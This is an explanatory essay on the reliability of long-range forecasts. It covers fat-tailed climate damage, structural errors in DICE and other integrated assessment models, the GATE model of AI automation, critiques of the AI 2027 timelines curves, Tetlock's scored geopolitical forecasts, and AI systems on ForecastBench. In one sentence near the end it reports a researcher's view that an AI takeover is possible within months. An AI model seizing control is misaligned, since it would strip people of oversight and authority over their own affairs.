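The warning still holds despite the objections, but the tail dominates the result only when damage rises steeply with warming and people are strongly averse to risk. With the damage function in the 2008 version of DICE, 10 °C of warming reduces output by only 19%. After two centuries of 2% growth, people would still be 44 times as rich as today, instead of 55 times. A fat-tailed temperature forecast changes little in such a model, because even extreme warming causes no catastrophe.

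In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2022) measured how quickly the upper tail falls in estimates of the social cost of carbon. Results from two of three widely used models did not support the theorem, but results from the third did at low discount rates. Previously published estimates gave it qualified support. These tests measure the tails that modelers built into their models, and the real tail may be thinner or fatter.

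Someone who cannot tell which tail is right should still take the fat one into account. In the worked example with a floor of 0.0001, giving the two densities equal odds produces an average worth of 150, half the fat-tailed figure but fifty times the thin-tailed one. Weitzman likewise concluded that fat tails favor larger emission cuts, but he could not say how much larger. How cautious to be when the figures are this sensitive to assumptions is a separate question, more about decisions than forecasts.

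### How many cases it takes to check a small probability

Counting how often catastrophes happen would settle much of this dispute, but small probabilities take a very long record to check. Suppose that the true chance of an event is 1% on each of many independent questions. One forecaster says 1% every time, and another says 0.1%. Their Brier scores on a single question are:

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not |
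|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.998001 | 0.000001 |

On 99 questions out of 100, nothing happens and the wrong forecaster gets the slightly better score. On average the right one is ahead, but only by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081 per question. The gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.018 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.00179. For the expected lead to reach two standard errors, the number of questions must be

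n = (2 × 0.00179 / 0.000081)² ≈ 2,000

With only 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that the event never happens, in which case the forecaster who was wrong by a factor of ten would get the better score.

Counting events is a more sensitive way to tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance than the Brier score, and it takes about 500 questions. That many questions would produce five events on average if the chance were 1% and half an event if it were 0.1%, so three or more events would be strong evidence against the lower figure. If the true chance is 1%, an evaluator would see three or more about seven times in eight. But the number of questions needed rises in inverse proportion to the probability. Telling a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance with the Brier score takes about 20,000 questions.

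We have only one history of civilization to test forecasts against. If each question covers a century, 2,000 of them would take 200,000 years. Overlapping periods would not help much because, as in the tests of growth forecasts, they are not independent. And a catastrophe that ended civilization would leave nobody to record it, so any record that exists will tend to make the forecaster who said 0.1% look more accurate than they are.

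Some rare disasters leave enough evidence to estimate how often they happen. Astronomers can do this for large asteroid impacts by using orbits and past collisions, and Weitzman used a figure of once in 100 million years for the largest. He knew of no comparable record for climate change, because a release of greenhouse gases as large and as fast as the present one may never have happened before.

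## Structural uncertainty: when the equations may be wrong

Like the forecaster in Weitzman's theorem, climate-economy modelers often treat only the parameters of their equations as uncertain. They run the model thousands of times with randomly drawn parameters and record the spread of the results, which measures parametric uncertainty. That spread doesn't include structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the equations are right, because every run uses the same equations.

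### A fault that no parameter value can fix

The carbon cycle in DICE-2016 has three boxes: the air, the upper ocean and the deep ocean. In each period, fixed shares of the carbon in one box move to its neighbors. If m lists the extra carbon in each box after an emission, and B is the table of shares, then

m in the next period = B × m

An emission fifty times as large makes m fifty times as large in every later period, so the share still in the air after a century stays the same. Folini, Kübler and colleagues (2022), in *The climate in climate economics*, compared pulses of 100 billion and 5,000 billion tons of carbon in equations of this form and got the same curve for both. Climate scientists expect the larger pulse to leave the air more slowly. Running the model with different numbers in B cannot show that effect, because no choice of numbers makes the remaining share depend on the size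 of the pulse.

Including it requires a different equation. Cai describes how Barrage and Nordhaus did this for DICE-2023 by replacing the old climate module with a version of FAIR, a simple model from climate science with four carbon reservoirs.

The old module also had no feedback from temperature to the carbon cycle. Dietz, Rezai and colleagues (2021) found in *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?* that leaving out such feedbacks makes a model's recommended carbon price too low.

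### Warming that came too late

Dietz and colleagues also found that economic models have too long a delay between an emission and the warming it causes. Later warming does less harm in present-value terms, so the recommended carbon price is again too low, and too sensitive to the discount rate. They concluded that economists should replace the climate modules in their models.

Folini and colleagues agreed that DICE-2016 was faulty but thought that its equations could stay. They tested the carbon cycle and the temperature equations separately. The equation for surface temperature is

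change in T = c × (F − λ × T − k × (T − deep-ocean temperature))

F is again the extra heat from greenhouse gases, λ × T is the heat a warmer surface sends back to space, and the last term is the heat that sinks into the deep ocean. The surface warms at a rate equal to c times the heat left after these two losses.

If the carbon dioxide in the air quadrupled overnight, this equation would give 0.74 °C of surface warming in the first five years with the parameters of DICE-2016, and about 2.9 °C with parameters fitted to the average of the detailed climate models. The eventual warming is nearly the same, at 6.2 °C and 6.5 °C respectively. So the equation was usable, and recalibrating its parameters was enough to fix the slow warming. Recalibration also improved the carbon cycle, although no choice of parameters could make it match the detailed models exactly.

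The slow warming was therefore a parametric error, but a standard uncertainty analysis would probably have missed it. Economists usually vary only the climate sensitivity, which is a poor guide to how fast the world warms. When Folini and colleagues did this with their recalibrated module, the range for the social cost of carbon came out too narrow. It was about 15% too high at the low end and 10% too low at the high end, compared with a full calibration to the least and most sensitive climate models.

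DICE-2016's slow warming was hardly visible in tests where carbon dioxide rose gradually, by 1% a year. The model also left too much carbon in the air. In runs with high emissions, this second error partly offset the slow warming, so temperatures fell within the range of the detailed models. When emissions fell steeply, the errors no longer offset each other, and DICE-2016 became far too warm. Even if all industrial emissions stopped at once, warming still reached 2 °C in DICE-2016, but it stayed below 1.7 °C in the recalibrated version. A government relying on DICE-2016 could have concluded that the 2 °C target could no longer be met.

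With the economic assumptions of DICE-2016, recalibrating the climate module barely changed the social cost of carbon, but this was partly luck, because the two versions agreed only near one discount rate. Folini and colleagues varied the discount rate net of output growth. The original module's estimate was roughly 20% below the recalibrated one at a net rate of about 4%, and roughly 30% above it at about 1%. Moving from 4% to 1% therefore multiplied the original estimate by a factor about 1.6 times too large (1.3 / 0.8), so the climate error made DICE-2016 overstate the effect of discounting.

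Estimates also differ between soundly calibrated climate models. Folini and colleagues combined three plausible temperature responses with three plausible carbon cycles. The resulting social cost of carbon varied by a factor of about four when damage rose with the square of warming, and by almost eight when damage rose with the cube. The choice of damage curve therefore affects how much the climate uncertainty matters.

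All these tests compare DICE with larger models. Folini and colleagues judged the historical record too noisy for calibration because gases other than carbon dioxide, aerosols, volcanoes and changes in land use have also affected temperature. The accuracy of a recalibrated module therefore depends on the climate models used to calibrate it.

### What agreement between models is worth

Researchers usually look for structural errors by comparing models built by different teams. Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018) compared six models in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*. The simplest was DICE, with 25 dynamic equations. One of the most complex was MIT's IGSM, which includes a full model of the atmosphere and oceans.

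The researchers varied population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity. Running the larger models on thousands of random values would have taken too long, so each team ran its model on a small grid of values. The researchers then fitted a simple formula to each model's results and ran the formulas on the random values.

Uncertainty about the three parameters mattered more than the differences between the six models. Productivity growth had the largest effect on most outcomes, which is plausible given how badly DICE's growth model did in hindcasts.

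It would be a mistake to conclude that structural errors are small. Suppose that each model's error has two parts, one that all the models share and one of its own. If the parts are independent, the typical error of the average of n models is

√(shared error² + own error² / n)

If six models each have an independent error of 10% and no shared error, their average is typically off by 4%. If they also share an error of 50%, the average is off by about 50%, but the models still differ from one another by only about 10%. Adding a hundred more models would not reduce the shared error.

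There are good reasons to expect models to share errors. Wilson, Guivarch and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating process-based integrated assessment models of climate change mitigation*, advise caution when models that share components or approaches agree. They add that comparison projects risk groupthink and that participants may remove outliers. They also cite research comparing projections with what countries had built, which found that detailed process models consistently underestimated how fast renewable energy would grow, even in runs that assumed strict climate policy.

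Gillingham and colleagues listed seven kinds of uncertainty, including coding errors and mistaken theories, and said they had studied only parametric uncertainty and, "to a limited extent," model uncertainty. Their result supports the claim that productivity forecasts are very uncertain more strongly than the claim that the models' equations are right.

### Adding what the models left out

Researchers can also deliberately change a model's structure to see how much the result changes. *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,823 estimates of that cost from 147 studies, many of which had made such changes. For emissions in about 2020, the published estimates had a median of $39 per ton, and a long upper tail raised the mean to $132. Estimates in the top tenth were much more likely than others to come from models in which climate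 damage persists or slows economic growth.

Many studies reported results with and without a particular change, so Moore and colleagues could estimate the effect of each one:

- A better representation of the climate raised the social cost of carbon by roughly half. So did tipping points that increase damage, lasting effects on output, and limits on how well money can replace things such as natural systems.
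- Giving more weight to losses of poor people more than doubled it.
- Letting policymakers learn about the climate over time tended to lower it.

Discounting explained 25% of the variation in the estimates. The choice of model and attempts to allow for doubt about the model together explained 24%, and lasting damage explained another 13%. Gillingham's team found that parameters matter more than structure, but it was asking a different question. It compared six existing models as they stood, while Moore's team counted changes that researchers had made because they thought existing models lacked something.

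Four increases of 50% would multiply an estimate by about five if they compounded. There is little evidence on whether they do, because most studies make only one or two changes. Moore and colleagues therefore trained a machine-learning model on the published estimates and used it to predict the results of other combinations of changes. They weighted the combinations using a survey of the studies' authors, who generally thought the published figures were too low. The resulting mean was $283, with a 5–95% range of $32 to $874. A June 2024 working-paper version gives a median of $185.

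The increase in the mean from $132 to $283 reflects both structural changes and the experts' preference for lower discount rates. The experts surveyed had published on these questions, and some may overrate the changes they introduced. The method also cannot account for anything that no study has modeled. Still, correcting structural errors one by one consistently raised the estimate. This suggests that the errors had mostly biased it downward, although researchers may have mainly looked for omissions whose correction would raise it.

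### Can a small error ruin a long forecast?

Every model simplifies, so some structural error is unavoidable. Modelers may hope that a nearly correct model gives nearly correct probabilities. Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith argued in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014) that this hope can fail badly. They used a simple rule for population growth. If x is this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, the model's forecast for next year is

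m = 4 × x × (1 − x)

Suppose that the real population instead follows a slightly different rule:

next year's population = m − 0.02 × m × (1 − m)

From the same starting point, the two rules never differ by more than half a percentage point in a single year. Here is what happens when both start at 10% of the maximum:

| Year | Model | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| 2 | 92.2% | 91.5% |
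| 4 | 82.2% | 84.9% |
| 5 | 58.5% | 50.8% |
| 7 | 11.3% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 40.2% | 0.4% |

An ecologist might know only that the population started between 9.99% and 10.01%, and run the model from thousands of points in that range. Every run would put the population between 36% and 44% at the end of the eighth year. The real population, starting anywhere in that range, would end at about 1% or less. The ecologist would have accounted for all the uncertainty about the starting point and still assigned no probability to the actual outcome.

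A slightly wrong equation is a worse problem than ordinary chaos, in which small differences at the start grow into large ones. If the equation is right, a forecaster can deal with chaos by running the model from many starting points and reporting probabilities. Frigg and colleagues argued that this remedy does not work when the equation is slightly wrong. Some philosophers call the problem the "hawkmoth effect," after the butterfly effect.

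Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016) that we can learn little about climate science from an example of this kind, because the danger depends on the model, the quantity and the time span. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019), Winsberg, Lukas Nabergall and Alejandro Navas also disputed the mathematical case for a general effect. A theorem may establish that some tiny change to an equation alters its long-run behavior, but it does not follow that a typical tiny change will soon ruin a forecast.

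The reply is convincing for a model like DICE. If the model's surface temperature starts 0.1 °C too high, the surface loses more heat and the error shrinks. A small error in the growth rate does accumulate, but only over decades. The most important structural errors in DICE are large ones, such as a missing tipping point or damage that slows growth in reality but not in the model. But the argument of Frigg and colleagues still holds for chaotic systems, and a forecaster who relies on a detailed model of one should have evidence that its probabilities are reliable that far ahead.

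Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith made a more general point in *Escape from Model-Land* (2019). A probability calculated from model runs describes the model, and it takes further evidence or judgment to turn it into a probability about the world. Suppose that 5% of runs end in a severe loss, and that the modeler sees a 20% chance that the model lacks something important. If p is the chance of a severe loss in that case, the overall chance is

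0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × p

This could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. More runs would make the 5% more precise but wouldn't narrow that range, because p has to come from outside the model.

### How modelers evaluate the detailed models

Wilson and colleagues, who include Thompson, reviewed the ways in which modelers test detailed process models and found six:

| Method | What modelers do | A main weakness |
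|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | Run the model over a past period | The future may not work like the past |
| Near-term observation | Compare old projections with later events | The models are not built for short-term swings |
| Stylized facts | Look for long-run patterns, such as energy use rising with economic growth | A mismatch is hard to trace to a cause |
| Model hierarchy | Compare the model with a much simpler one | Some processes are hard to simplify |
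| Model comparison | Give several models the same assumptions | The models may share errors |
| Sensitivity analysis | Vary the inputs and parameters | It does not address structural uncertainty |

They proposed using the methods together, so that one could make up for the weaknesses of another. In their example, a modeler wants to know whether a model is suitable for studying renewable energy. Long-run patterns suggest that its growth rates are reasonable, if conservative. Recent data show that it underestimates how fast countries are building renewables. The modeler then relaxes the limits on growth and updates the costs.

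Wilson and colleagues judge a model by whether it suits the question, whether users can interpret its results and find it credible, and whether it is relevant to their decisions. They do not include accuracy about the future, and they say that evaluation does not make these models better at predicting it, which in their view is not the models' purpose. These criteria are reasonable for a model that works out the cheapest way to limit warming to 2 °C, but they are less helpful to someone who wants to know what will happen if a government takes a particular decision.

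Even a good fit to past data may not establish which equations are right. In one study, several combinations of parameters reproduced past energy demand for transport about equally well. Short records can also mislead. During the 2000s, global emissions ran near the top of the range projected in the late 1990s, which suggested that the range was too low. A later comparison covering 1990 to 2020 found emissions near the middle of the projections.

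Wilson and colleagues left DICE, PAGE and FUND out of the scheme because readers can easily see how such small models produce their results. For them, the harder question is whether assumptions such as the discount rate and the damage function are defensible. With a detailed model, evaluators first have to work out which of its many parts produced the answer.

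## Integrated assessment models of AI itself

Economists and AI researchers have begun building models that treat AI much as DICE treats carbon dioxide. In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI published GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which it called an integrated assessment model of AI automation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published narrower models that estimate when AI will be able to do AI research.

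### From computing power to growth

Like DICE, GATE models a loop. Investment buys computing power, which makes AI more capable. More capable AI takes over tasks from people, and the extra output pays for more investment. *GATE* (2025), the paper that introduces the model, divides the loop into three parts.

The first part turns money into "effective compute", the computation that the world's AI chips can do in a year multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Research improves both chips and software. For software, the default rule is

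growth rate of efficiency = θ × S^(−0.32) × R^0.14

S is efficiency, R is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant set so that growth starts at 70% a year. Doubling research spending raises the growth rate by about 10%. Each doubling of efficiency lowers it by about 20%, because new ideas become harder to find.

The second part turns effective compute into automation. AI can initially do about 10% of all economically useful tasks. The share stays there until AI developers can train a system with roughly 10^30.5 operations. After that, every tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do all of them at 10^36.5. Running a trained system for longer can replace training, up to a limit.

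The third part turns automation into output, with a production function close to the one in DICE:

Y = A × K^0.35 × (human and AI labor)^0.65

Tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. Suppose that unlimited AI labor did a share f of all tasks, people moved to the others, and capital stayed the same. With the default settings, output would be 1/(1 − f)^1.65 times as large as with no automation. The last column uses the strictest bottleneck that the model allows:

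| Share of tasks automated | Output multiplied by (default) | Output multiplied by (strictest) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 45 | 6 |

A solver then finds the investments that maximize people's discounted well-being. Users can change dozens of settings, such as the computation needed for full automation, the returns to research and the discount rate. The model produces yearly projections of world output, consumption, investment, the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks automated.

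The discount rate in GATE looks like a mistake. The default of 5% is based on published rates for discounting future consumption, which correspond to r in the Ramsey rule, but the equation uses it as δ, the rate for discounting well-being. A lower δ would probably lead to a solution with even more investment in AI.

### What replaces productivity and damage

Growth in DICE depends mainly on the productivity trend. GATE holds productivity, A, constant, so its growth depends mainly on the equations for chip and software efficiency. These equations are based on little data. The returns to chip research are estimated from data on graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2022, and the exponent of 0.14 comes largely from a study of the chess program Stockfish.

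The automation curve has the same role here as the damage function in climate-economy models. Its shape is an assumption, and its upper end is set at 10^36.5 operations, far beyond any data. That figure comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the requirement from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. It is about 60 billion times the largest training run at the model's starting date. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI gives a plausible range of 10^33 to 10^41 and takes the current trend in computing to be a factor of 100,000 per decade. If that pace held, the range alone would spread the date of full automation over 16 years.

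The curve is also hard to compare with data because nobody measures the share of tasks that AI has automated. Epoch AI got the initial 10% by solving for the value that makes the model's spending on computing match actual spending.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, tested how doubt about the curve affects investment in AI. By default, investors in the model know that AI will eventually do every task. In the test, they instead thought there was a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks, and the returns to research were also lower. Initial investment in AI fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. Lowering the returns to research alone barely changed the figure, so most of the fall came from doubt about the curve.

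Growth was less sensitive. In the default run, it could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then combined the two changes with a third, which prevented workers from moving to other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and it passed 30% around full automation. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years. Potlogea and Ho concluded that confidence in either direction is hard to defend, and that confident skeptics are especially hard to understand.

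Their runs are weaker evidence against the skeptics than this suggests. Making investors doubtful changes only what they believe, and AI still eventually does everything in all the runs. The runs therefore don't test the view that many tasks will stay out of reach.

### GATE's prediction for 2025

One of GATE's figures can already be checked. In the default run, AI investment is $25 trillion in 2025, more than a hundred times the $200 billion that Epoch AI estimated for 2024. The same run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

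"GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation" suggests that the world may be investing too little in AI, or that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The investment figure can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because the solver calculates what people ought to invest rather than what they will. DICE's optimal run has the same problem. A fairer test would run GATE with actual investment and compare the resulting growth with actual growth.

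In its documentation, Epoch AI describes the runs as conditional, not as its own forecasts. It warns that the solver can fail at some settings and expects the model to predict poorly near and after full automation. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a shorter announcement, recommends reading the results as a qualitative description. The model leaves out robots, which would slow automation if included, and progress in other technologies, which would speed up growth. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, the model still needs calibrating with real-world data before it can give realistic predictions. The GATE paper proposes a version with wages and interest rates. Because these prices reflect what people expect, economists could use them to check the model earlier.

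### The curve behind "AI 2027"

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI might become superhuman during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. A separate timelines model supported the first step, the arrival of a "superhuman coder" that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

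One version of that model extrapolates the time horizon, a measure from METR, which evaluates AI systems. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and another, Eli Lifland, thought it would need 10 years. Each gave about a 40% chance that the doubling time would stay constant and about a 40% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

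The computational physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, pointed out a strange property of the second curve. The doubling times add up to a finite total:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. The table counts a working year as 2,000 hours and leaves out any speedup from AI doing research:

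| Time horizon at start | Time horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

A Reddit user put the 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation. The most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

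METR's 11 data points couldn't justify choosing one curve over another. When titotal fitted two curves to them, both fitted about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. It is similarly hard to choose between damage curves A and B using data up to 1.5 °C, where they nearly agree.

The critique also included a simple hindcast, in which the model was run backward. It implied that AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the model's own forecasters had put the gain from AI tools at 3–30%. The write-up for the second version of the timelines model included a curve fitted to scores on a test of research engineering, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.

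### Replies and revisions

Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication, agreed with parts of it and promised changes to the write-up. An updated model in June 2025 treated the 10% as uncertain. Lifland still considered the model the "least bad" available and argued that publishing it let others criticize it. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* objected that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

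The criticism of the curve is sound, because much of what readers might have attributed to data came from the forecasters' judgment. But steady doubling isn't necessarily the right choice either. Later evidence that AI progress has sped up favors some upward bend, though not this one in particular.

The forecasts have moved in both directions. Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms top human experts, moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November, partly because of corrections to the model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system that an AI company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep.

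By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method. The forecasters didn't know which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In this method, the part of the speedup above 1 keeps doubling, so if programmers work 1.2 times as fast with AI, the next values are 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6. Employees can report such speedups now, but the forecasters still have to decide what speedup corresponds to full automation.

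### The forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026, METR published an estimate based on eleven weeks of research at the AI company Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on a combined index of tests (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the questions gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI now caused about 80% of the extra speed.

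Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. The figure follows from METR's numbers:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Replacing 1.9 with 1.1 or 2.9 gives 1.1 or 2.5 respectively, before allowing for uncertainty in the 80%. METR thought faster growth in training computation could not explain the acceleration, but it removed the evidence for this from the public report. Outsiders therefore can't audit that step the way Füssel audited DICE.

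All the update's authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

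Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also reports that many others remain skeptical.

### Which predictions will fall due

Some of the predictions in "AI 2027" were for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. In July 2026, newer data raised the 65% figure to about 75%. The forecasters were grading their own work, but they had published the predictions beforehand, so others can repeat the grading.

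By the start of 2028, evaluators should have strong evidence on whether a superhuman AI researcher exists, even though the definition of one depends on what a company would prefer to do. Few of DICE's projections can be tested that soon.

The claims about society are harder to test. "AI 2027" predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. If AI can replace AI researchers in 2027, that will support the first part of the argument, but it won't show how quickly factories, hospitals and governments will change, or whether GATE is right about growth. World output in 2035 will be evidence on those questions, but it won't reveal the effect of a particular policy. GATE's users can tax chips or cap training runs in the model and compare the result with the baseline, but nobody can observe that difference in the world, just as nobody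 can observe the social cost of carbon.

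## How far ahead human and AI forecasters have been shown to see

Nobody can yet score forecasts of how AI will change world output by 2035, but some older long-range forecasts have come due. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated people how world politics would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

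### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 considered 21 candidates each time, nearly all countries, and estimated the chance that each would declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test explosion. In 1997, forecasters also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would secede. Tetlock had picked only places where a change was conceivable, so Iceland, for example, was not among the possible nuclear powers.

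In a follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the same researchers reported how well the forecasters had told the two outcomes apart. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about a country that went on to test a bomb is higher than a randomly chosen forecast about a country that did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. At 25 years, people who had worked professionally on nuclear weapons scored 0.97 and generalists scored 0.89. At 5 years they scored 0.98 and 0.93, so the specialists told the outcomes apart almost as well at 25 years as at 5.

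The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Someone who gave 2% to every country that later tested a bomb and 1% to all the others would score a perfect 1, although 2% was far too low. The Brier score does penalize such errors, and the specialists did well on it too:

| Average Brier score | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
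| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Specialists were no better than others at forecasting border changes, and everyone did much worse over 25 years than over 10. The AUC fell from 0.86 at 5 years to 0.75 at 25. The forecasters' Brier score was 0.15, only slightly better than the 0.17 that someone would have scored by knowing in advance what share of the borders would change and giving that percentage every time.

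In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast suggests a reason for the difference. Nuclear programs are so technical that even a well-informed newspaper reader will miss or misread important details, while a border dispute is easier for an outsider to follow. This explanation is plausible, but two topics are too few to test it.

The 0.97 rests on very few events, because only three candidates became declared nuclear powers. India and Pakistan tested bombs within weeks of each other in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006. The significance tests treated 126 combinations of candidate, starting year and horizon as separate cases, but the same countries appear repeatedly, so the count overstates the evidence, as it did with the overlapping growth forecasts. There were also only 15 nuclear specialists across the two years.

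The forecasts were also easy because most of the candidates were never likely to change. Across both topics, 65% of the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues attributed the predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history." But easy questions can't explain why specialists beat generalists on the same questions. Specialists gave the three new nuclear powers an average chance of 71–75% of going nuclear within 25 years, compared with 51–54% from generalists. Specialists also gave Iran a slightly higher chance, 52% compared with 46%, but they were still more accurate when the researchers compared only these four countries.

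Forecasters in 1997 also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next ten years, specialists put it at 5% and generalists at 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one in those ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 on the 10- and 25-year questions, compared with 0.73 for the generalists. Twenty-five years without nuclear use don't show who was right about the risk. Even if the risk had been 5% every year, there would have been a 28% chance (0.95^25) that no one used a nuclear weapon in that time.

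### Why few older forecasts can be scored

Unusually, Tetlock's forecasters gave probabilities for clearly defined events. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser describes looking for other forecasts of at least ten years that could be scored. He found it difficult to learn much from the old forecasts, often because their wording was too vague. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 but did not define "reliable."

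Some forecasts gave precise figures. One from 1972 put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. But even precise forecasts can be hard to check, because the data needed may not exist. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

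Forecasters also rarely attached probabilities, so most of their forecasts can't be given a Brier score. Most also lack a simple baseline for comparison, such as an extrapolation of the trend at the time, so a correct forecast may just have been an easy one. Grading can introduce errors too. In a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, the graders marked a 1975 forecast about space-communication antennas in 1985 as wrong by 13 years, because the antennas had already been in place in 1972.

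The record of old forecasts is mostly too poor to show whether long-range forecasting is possible. Anyone who wants to score an AI system's forecasts for 2050 should therefore write down the probabilities, the exact criteria, the data source and a simple baseline today.

### What forecasters in 2022 expected of AI

Some forecasts from a newer set can now be checked against outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock also works, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters had outstanding records on earlier, mostly short-range questions.

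One tournament question asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Scored on this question alone, the superforecasters' forecast gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that, across the AI advances in the tournament that did happen, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

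These averages may overstate how good the experts were, because they cover only things that happened. Someone who expected every advance to come early would have done better still, however many false alarms they raised. But the Olympiad forecast looked only three years ahead and was badly wrong, and the people with the best short-range records missed by the most. Tetlock's specialists had done well over 25 years, but they were forecasting something that, unlike AI, changes slowly.

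### AI systems against the best human forecasters

FRI also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. It has two kinds of question:

- Software generates dataset questions from statistical series, such as share prices, economic indicators and counts of violent events.
- Market questions come from sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, where people are already forecasting or betting on the same events.

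In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters by their accuracy. AI had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. The new leader, a system from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

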